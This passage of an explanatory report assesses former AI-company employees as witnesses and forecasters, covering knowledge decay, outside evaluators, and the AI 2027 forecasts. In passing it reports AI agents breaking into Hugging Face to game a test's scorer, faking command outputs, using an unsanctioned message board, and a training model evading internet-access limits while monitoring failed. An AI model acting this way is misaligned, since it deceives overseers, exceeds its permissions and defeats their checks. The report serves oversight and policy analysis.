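OpenAI replied that the restructuring would strengthen the nonprofit, and that its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public interest alongside profit. It said Anthropic had a similar structure, and that some of "these former employees" now worked there. The letter's organisers told Goldman that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic. OpenAI may have been referring to Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic and joined the court brief but hadn't signed this letter.

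On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. That October, the two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on conditions. The nonprofit would appoint the commercial company's directors, and its safety committee would keep the power to stop a model's release. At least on paper, the signatories had won their central demand, though they had wanted the officials to block the restructuring. OpenAI said it had changed its plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general, and didn't mention its former employees.

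## How long inside knowledge stays useful

When Daniel Kokotajlo testified in New York in October 2026, he had left OpenAI about 30 months earlier. The models he had known were long obsolete, but much of what he knew about how the company made decisions could still have been true. AI companies replace their best models within months but are slower to change what they reward people for, how teams behave under pressure, or who has the final say over a launch.

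Inside knowledge can also lose its value without becoming false. An engineer who leaves in March after working with an unreleased model knows something outsiders don't, but only until the company releases the model in June. Alex Turner's account of his messages to Google's managers describes past events, so it will be as accurate in ten years as it is now, but by then it may reveal little about how Google operates.

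Legislators therefore need to ask when a witness saw something, as the senators failed to do when William Saunders described OpenAI's weak access controls.

### Counting in doublings

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Its growth gives a rough idea of how quickly knowledge about models goes out of date. Several recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) if a witness testifies *m* months after leaving. Kokotajlo testified 30 months after he left, which is 7.5 doublings, or a factor of about 180. If the best models could manage five-minute tasks when he left, the trend implies that they could manage fifteen-hour tasks when he testified.

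| Witness | Months from leaving to testifying | Doublings at 4 months each | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | 7 | 1.75 | 3.4 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| Kokotajlo | 30 | 7.5 | 180 times | 20 times | 1,000 times |
| Turner | 4 | 1 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Coxon | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

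The table illustrates how much the models changed, but it doesn't measure how much each witness forgot. Kokotajlo's argument that developers can't look up a model's goals in a blueprint was as sound in 2026 as in 2024.

Researchers disagree about the doubling time. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements, has estimated it at about seven months using models since 2019 and about three months using only those since 2024. The choice of estimate hardly affects the figure for Jacob Coxon, but it changes Kokotajlo's by a factor of 50. The calculation also assumes that the trend held until October 2026.

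Measurements of individual models are uncertain too. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate it was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A witness who had seen only the 80% figure might reasonably have thought little had changed.

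The one-month figure for the age of Coxon's inside knowledge is correct only for Anthropic. He spent four months there, so he must have left OpenAI by about May 2026, before its agents attacked Hugging Face and before it began training its next model in August. His knowledge of OpenAI was therefore at least five months old.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", is mostly about habits that change slowly. He had been at the company for three and a half years. His LinkedIn profile lists him on its Safety Systems team for the last two years, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). He had worked on 12 launches, so he could describe what usually happened as well as one-off failures.

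Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. According to Globes, he argued that trial and error makes occasional failures almost inevitable, and that those failures become more serious as models become more capable. A company might not get another try after a bad enough failure.

Robinson, for example, cited a model in training that got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI had disclosed the incident, but Robinson could put it in context for readers who might have taken it for a freak accident.

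He compared this with nuclear power plants, which engineers design so that neither a broken part nor a worker's mistake is enough to cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor than this". He wanted them to use the safety expertise that other industries have. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

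His experience best equipped him to report on the pace of work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wrote that he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were always busy with the project in front of them. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays an account from Business Insider, adds that he came to think safety also needs incentives from outside the companies.

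Saunders had told the Senate much the same about launch dates in 2024. The two men left more than two and a half years apart and had different jobs, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the pressure persisted. But Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff, and their criticism may have partly shaped how he saw his own experience.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes the employee as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He didn't blame the problem on bad employees. If he is right, replacing a few managers wouldn't solve it, and his description could remain accurate for years.

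OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused some training in August and September. It also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI didn't address whether safety staff had enough time between launches, which was the part of the criticism that was hardest for outsiders to check.

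Even habits that usually change slowly can change suddenly after a crisis or a change of leadership. Kokotajlo's knowledge of OpenAI's exit papers was accurate in April 2024 but mostly out of date by the end of May, because the company had changed them after he and others objected. Robinson's account could become outdated too. He cited Paul Christiano's warning about losing control of AI. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had recently joined OpenAI's board and may now be able to change some of the habits Robinson described.

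### Keeping up from outside

Former employees can update some of their knowledge by reading what the companies publish, mainly incident reports and the safety reports that accompany new models, often called system cards. In August 2026 OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research (Fortune, 2026). Kokotajlo drew on OpenAI's disclosures for part of his New York testimony. Former employees have an advantage over academics in reading these documents, but it shrinks as the company changes its tests and the people who wrote the old reports leave.

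Former employees can learn from new research posts about subjects that barely existed when they worked at the company. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents involving agents at all the major AI companies. Someone who left in early 2024 had probably never seen hundreds of agents working together, but could learn about it from reports like this.

Former employees can still learn unpublished information from contacts inside the company, but they pass it on second-hand. Four months after he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo could tell Fortune roughly how many of its AGI safety staff had gone, but couldn't speak to the reasons behind every departure. He suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. This was a guess, and his contacts may have skewed it, since people tend to stay in touch with the colleagues they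 agreed with.

Such contacts have probably become riskier for current staff since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### What one employee could see

Some of the gaps in a former employee's knowledge were there before they left. Large companies divide information between teams, partly to protect trade secrets. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited discussion of some sensitive projects to staff cleared for them. Limits like these address the security weakness Saunders described, but they also mean people who leave later may know less about work outside their own team.

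After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind it, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. A researcher who resigned that autumn could have worked at OpenAI throughout the investigation without being able to test the model herself.

Before relying on a former employee's general statement about "the company", a legislator should ask which teams' work they could see.

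### Outside evaluators

A government can get current information about a company without waiting for someone to resign, because outside evaluators can inspect the company's records while it is still using the systems in question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, is the fullest account of such an inspection so far.

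Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board. The three interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and ran experiments on another model that had taken part.

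OpenAI originally said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. From these records, METR and Redwood found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A former employee who left before July could have suspected this but couldn't have checked it against the agents' reasoning.

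The investigators could also ask for more when the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and for their third visit OpenAI supplied a much broader set covering most of the agents on the message board. A former employee usually can't go back and check a memory against the files.

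However, the investigators couldn't use the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly. They had so much text to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also faked some of the output from their own commands, though the fakes that the investigators noticed were small tests.

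OpenAI also set the dates in scope, and both sides agreed on seven questions. These didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how good its own investigation was. METR had earlier argued that such an investigation should examine how an agent's motives arise in training. Someone who had worked on the training or sat in the internal meetings could know more about the excluded questions than the investigators, though a confidentiality agreement would probably stop her from publishing what she knew.

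#### Terms of publication

METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work at OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained over a hundred. They could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe it. At the top of the report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

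METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A former employee who never intends to return is under less of this pressure.

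In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced the details on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers:

- The first tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on this basis.
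- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- The third tier adds access close to an employee's. METR is the only organisation in it so far.

Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could give METR a knowledge of Anthropic's habits that it could not gain of OpenAI's in six days there.

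The publication terms are better than those at OpenAI. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The same week, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Information about how a model works can be commercially valuable but also necessary for judging its risks.

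Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and banks don't choose them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The test will come the first time METR wants to publish something Anthropic would much rather keep private.

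Evaluators could also check what former employees say. If METR's access at Anthropic includes code review records, METR could test Coxon's claim that people no longer check AI-written code carefully.

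## Forecasts written by former employees

Former OpenAI employees wrote or co-wrote two of the most widely read AI forecasts, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Readers can't check a forecast against a company's records, so until its date arrives they have to judge it by the forecaster's method and past record. If working at OpenAI made these forecasts better, and not just better known, there should be evidence of inside knowledge in their inputs or results.

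### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

Kokotajlo wrote his first well-known forecast before he had inside access to any frontier AI company, so it serves as a rough control case. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It described each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could manage.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions that its author found in the essay.

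| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

One of Kokotajlo's most impressive correct forecasts was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He also expected AI revenue to cover training costs within a year or so. He wrongly predicted that the number of chatbot users would no longer be growing quickly by 2024 and that many new factories would be easing the chip shortage. The grader thought he had done better on technical claims than on social ones and, if anything, had underestimated the models.

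The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so the grading wasn't fully independent. Since Kokotajlo had described one possible future instead of making a list of bets, the grader also had to decide what counted as a prediction.

A harsher grader would probably still have found this a good record for 2021. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't notice the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote it. He was less free to speculate in public while he worked there, and his promised sequel about 2027 didn't appear until after he left.

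Kokotajlo was already good at forecasting before he joined OpenAI, so readers who credit his skill to his time there may be mistaking a reason he was hired for a result of the job. A company that hires people because they understand where AI is going will later have former employees who forecast well, even if they learned nothing there.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024) ends the introduction to *Situational Awareness* with "Let me tell you what we see", where "we" means the small group of people building the technology. But he had said he relied on public information, general knowledge of the field and gossip, and his main argument requires nothing else.

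Aschenbrenner measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. He estimated roughly the same gain from better algorithms, which each year reduced the computing power needed to get the same result. Multiplied together, the two gains increased what he called effective compute about tenfold a year, or about 10,000-fold over the four years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027.

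He then added gains from "unhobbling", by which he meant changes that let a model use abilities it already has. A chatbot that answers one message at a time can do much more with the same underlying model if developers let it use tools, reason at length and work on a task for days. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* explains that Aschenbrenner tried to convert these gains into effective compute as well, although they are harder to measure.

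The last step in Aschenbrenner's forecast goes from effective compute to ability. Models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, according to the abstract for a talk he gave that September (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). Another jump of that size by 2027 would produce a system that could do an AI researcher's job, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

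Aschenbrenner's growth rates were reasonable, and outsiders could check them against public estimates. His comparison of models with schoolchildren is weaker. GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school student but was far worse at finishing a long project, so it didn't match any one school level, and nobody knows how much effective compute separates a student from a researcher. Someone who had used unreleased models might judge this better than an outsider. But readers couldn't test that judgment, and Aschenbrenner didn't describe any unreleased result that supported it.

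*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), by an outside grader, judged three of the major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The one judged wrong was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would not keep up. This error weakens the essay's argument that the United States should protect its lead by guarding its AI companies' secrets, because guarding them achieves less if free models stay close behind. The grader lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the scorecard more trustworthy than most. The prediction about AGI stays open until the end of 2027.

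### From time horizons to an automated coder

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which in early 2027 builds an AI that can take over the coding in AI research. Research then speeds up, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has AI far more capable than any person. AI 2027 is long, with five research supplements supporting the story. Aschenbrenner's essay is also long, at 165 pages according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

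The timelines supplement contains the model that supports the 2027 date. Its main forecasters were Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, and Nikola Jurkovic. Neither had worked at OpenAI. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, has one of the clearest explanations of their model.

The simpler version of the model starts from METR's public measurements, in which the best AI model in early 2025 had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The forecasters assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They then chose the time horizon at which they would expect a "superhuman coder", which titotal describes as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, and Lifland chose ten years.

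They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Each gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two thresholds, counting 1.5 months as 250 working hours and ten years as 20,000.

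| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic makes a difference of 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight on the superexponential curve. The choice of curve can therefore matter more than the meaning of "superhuman coder", although METR had measured neither.

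The model then shortens all these times, because an AI that helps with research brings the next AI sooner. The authors call this speedup uplift. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast as it would without AI. Companies know more about uplift than outsiders do, because it depends on how their own engineers work.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second, more complicated version. They estimated when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, METR's public test of machine-learning research engineering. Then they added time for each remaining gap between scoring well on that test and doing the real job, such as working with much larger codebases.

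| Step | Main input | Did it need inside access? |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: growth in computing power | Public estimates | No |
| *Situational Awareness*: better algorithms | Public estimates | No, though companies had better figures |
| *Situational Awareness*: unhobbling | Known techniques and the author's judgement | No |
| *Situational Awareness*: from effective compute to AGI | The comparison with schoolchildren | No, but it could have helped |
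| *AI 2027*: current time horizon and its growth | METR's measurements | No |
| *AI 2027*: horizon needed for a superhuman coder | The forecasters' estimates | No, but it could have helped |
| *AI 2027*: uplift | The forecasters' estimates, and later company surveys | Partly |
| *AI 2027*: from superhuman coder to superintelligence | The authors' estimates | No company had seen this happen |

### The dispute over the curve

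titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings fits into 45 months (4.5 months divided by 0.1). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. A forecast should depend more than that on how capable AI is today.

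Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30% in 2022–2024. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores for their preferred version of the model, but the code used dates they had chosen themselves instead. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model.

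Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several of these points, including the one about the graph, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended estimating factors that nobody had measured, because a model without them would omit some of the most relevant ones. He thought time horizons might well grow superexponentially because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also called the model the "least bad" one available. His updated version, which had medians of 2029 and 2030, still put the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at roughly 25–40%.

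*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a review of the dispute, argued that titotal had in several places demanded too close a match with past data. That is fair, since a new technology has too little past data for any model to match closely. But titotal was right that the charts and code made the forecast look more like a measurement than it was. The forecast date came mostly from the judgement of well-informed people, and the model let readers see which judgements mattered.

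titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. More data will eventually separate such curves, but slowly. Ignoring uplift, ten months of growth from 15 minutes gives about 70 minutes on the authors' exponential curve and 78 minutes on their superexponential one, a gap too small for METR to measure reliably. After 30 months, in the autumn of 2027, the figures are 25 hours and about 340 hours. AI 2027's good results on time horizons in 2025 therefore say little about whether the controversial curve is right.

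### How AI 2027 did in its first year

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events. They concluded that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
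| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over all 15 gave a higher figure, 75%. They also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result, so outsiders can redo the scoring, but the figures people usually quote still come from their own scoring.

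The time-horizon result depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model that led to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the mistaken graph. Most readers in 2025 had seen the graph, not the runs, so the lower score is a better measure of what the forecasters had told the public.

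The worst result was for uplift, which they scored at about 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo later explained that uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but that they had overestimated its level in early 2025. This weakens the case for inside knowledge more than any other result, because a recent employee ought to know how much AI helps engineers at a frontier company, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI only a year earlier. His experience may have been out of date, or he may never have been able to measure uplift.

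Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with Kokotajlo's organisation, covers a public survey about the same year and allows a partial comparison with a larger group of forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 (the actual score was 81%) and only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. AI 2027 also overestimated the benchmark score, but its revenue forecast was much more accurate. Having worked at OpenAI could have helped with that forecast, though newspapers often reported the company's revenue and internal targets.

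A pace of 65% also doesn't mean the authors were surprised. One of them commented under *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he had thought it about 80% likely that things would go more slowly. The authors considered the scenario plausible, but many readers thought it was the one they considered most likely.

### Changing dates

The authors have revised their forecasts in both directions. Around the time AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, partly because of the model. A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. By February 2026, his median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Lifland had been more cautious from the start. When the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he put his own median at 2030 because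 he expected the model to contain mistakes.

Their forecasts then got earlier again. In August 2026 their organisation published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which estimates that events were moving at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace. Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Part of the rise since February came from a change in which predictions they counted. They dropped their benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and some predictions about computing power, most of which had gone well. They also admitted that parts of the story for 2026 were wrong. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than OpenBrain.

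The update forecasts an "automated coder", which is slightly less capable than a superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of AI 2027's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The authors now prefer to forecast the arrival of an automated coder from coding uplift instead of time horizons. They subtract 1 from the uplift to get the part that AI adds, and assume that this part doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

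This method is simpler than the old one, but nobody knows today's uplift very well. METR's experiment with software developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the uplift at 4 on average. If the other numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in spring 2029 if the true uplift is 1.2 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

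Inside access would help most in estimating this number, but Kokotajlo took his evidence from METR, Anthropic's surveys and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, the outside safety researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. More than two years after leaving OpenAI, he relied on the same sources as any other well-connected forecaster.

The update also says the authors' dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, which leaves out any slowdown by governments or companies. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks. If the automated coder comes late, the authors could reasonably blame such pauses, which makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the model's 70%, to allow for things the model might have missed.

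### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known case against this kind of forecast, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. They argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise the buildings and the work. A hospital or a bank can't hand decisions to an AI system as soon as it passes an exam, because mistakes can do serious harm and the law often requires a person to be responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that exam scores show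 how useful a system is, since exams don't test the hardest parts of a lawyer's job, for instance.

This argument is strong against anyone who expects AI to replace most workers soon after it can do their tasks. It is weaker against AI 2027, because the crucial events in that story happen inside one company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain needs its own engineers, not hospitals, to adopt its AI, and AI companies adopt their own tools faster than almost anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has delays too, since even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run and needs feedback from real users. The low uplift in AI 2027's first grading fits their view, but the fast growth in revenue suggests that customers are adopting AI more quickly than Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected.

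The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Members of both teams later wrote a joint article about what they agree on. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says he gives some probability to very late dates, partly because smart people such as the "normal technology" team disagree with him. The two sides' predictions also don't differ much until AI is close to human level in all areas, so the events of 2025 and 2026 couldn't settle the argument.

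### What a panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, whose median date was 2047.

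These dates are about two decades later than Kokotajlo's, partly because they are for a different milestone. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is much harder than automating the coding at one company, and also harder than meeting OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

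The definition explains only part of the gap. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when AI will match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, a standard about as demanding as the institute's AGI. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after automated coding, and Lifland expected it about two years after. If automated coding arrives around 2030, they would expect the panel's AGI in the early 2030s. Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about how much automated coding would speed up everything else.

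The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. But AI 2027 and the public survey were too optimistic about benchmark results for 2025, so good scores on a particular test aren't enough to decide between 2030 and 2050.

William Saunders said that AGI could arrive within three years, a period that ends in September 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that would be weak evidence that he was wrong, because he said only that this was possible.

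### The readers

AI 2027 reached far more people than "What 2026 Looks Like" did when it first appeared. titotal quotes the authors as saying that almost a million people visited their website within a few weeks. They also gave talks at Harvard University and OpenAI.

Kokotajlo's former job can explain only part of this. By 2025 ChatGPT had made AI a subject for newspapers, Alexander brought his blog's large audience, and a story about the end of the world is easier to read than a technical report. But journalists regularly introduced Kokotajlo as the man who had risked his equity to criticise OpenAI, and that history gave them a reason to interview him that they didn't have for academic forecasters. Aschenbrenner, who launched an investment fund alongside his essay, also benefited from the story of his dismissal. Having worked at OpenAI more clearly affects how many people read these forecasts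 than how accurate the forecasts are.

*Situational Awareness* had some influential readers. Ivanka Trump, who held no office at the time, recommended it on X in September 2024. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a government project, but that doesn't prove the commission got the idea from him.

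In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read AI 2027 and worried about the kind of risks it describes. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In AI 2027, the race with China also keeps the fictional company OpenBrain from slowing down, so Vance had either taken that part of the story seriously or believed it already.

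## How independent former employees are

Former employees no longer answer to the company they criticise, but some still own part of it, work for one of its rivals or resent how it treated them. These ties can bias what they say in opposite directions. Someone with OpenAI equity loses money if a warning frightens investors away, while someone OpenAI has dismissed may be glad to give one. It therefore helps to consider separately which way each tie would bias the person.

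### Equity

Jacob Coxon made an unusually clean financial break with Anthropic, resigning two months before any of his equity there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Leaving then probably cost him a lot of money, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* cites reports that the company might seek a valuation of up to $2 trillion, compared with $1.25 trillion on the private market. Coxon also said he was leaving the AI industry, according to The Next Web, so he has no new AI employer to please.

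His remaining OpenAI equity gives him a reason to criticize OpenAI less, but he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and was, if anything, harsher about OpenAI. In posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* covers more of the thread, including his suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably reduce the value of his equity.

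Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years. Axios presumes that their stock had already vested, so they would have given up future pay but kept what they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI equity but kept it. His willingness to lose it is still good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

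### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has more obvious conflicts of interest. OpenAI dismissed him, and he then started an investment fund that profits from the growth of AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his side of his dismissal from OpenAI to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he had written an internal memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, citing a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers. He considered sharing it normal practice. He also said the company had told him that the memo was a major reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

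OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Both agree that he shared a document, but they disagree about how sensitive it was and why the company reacted as it did.

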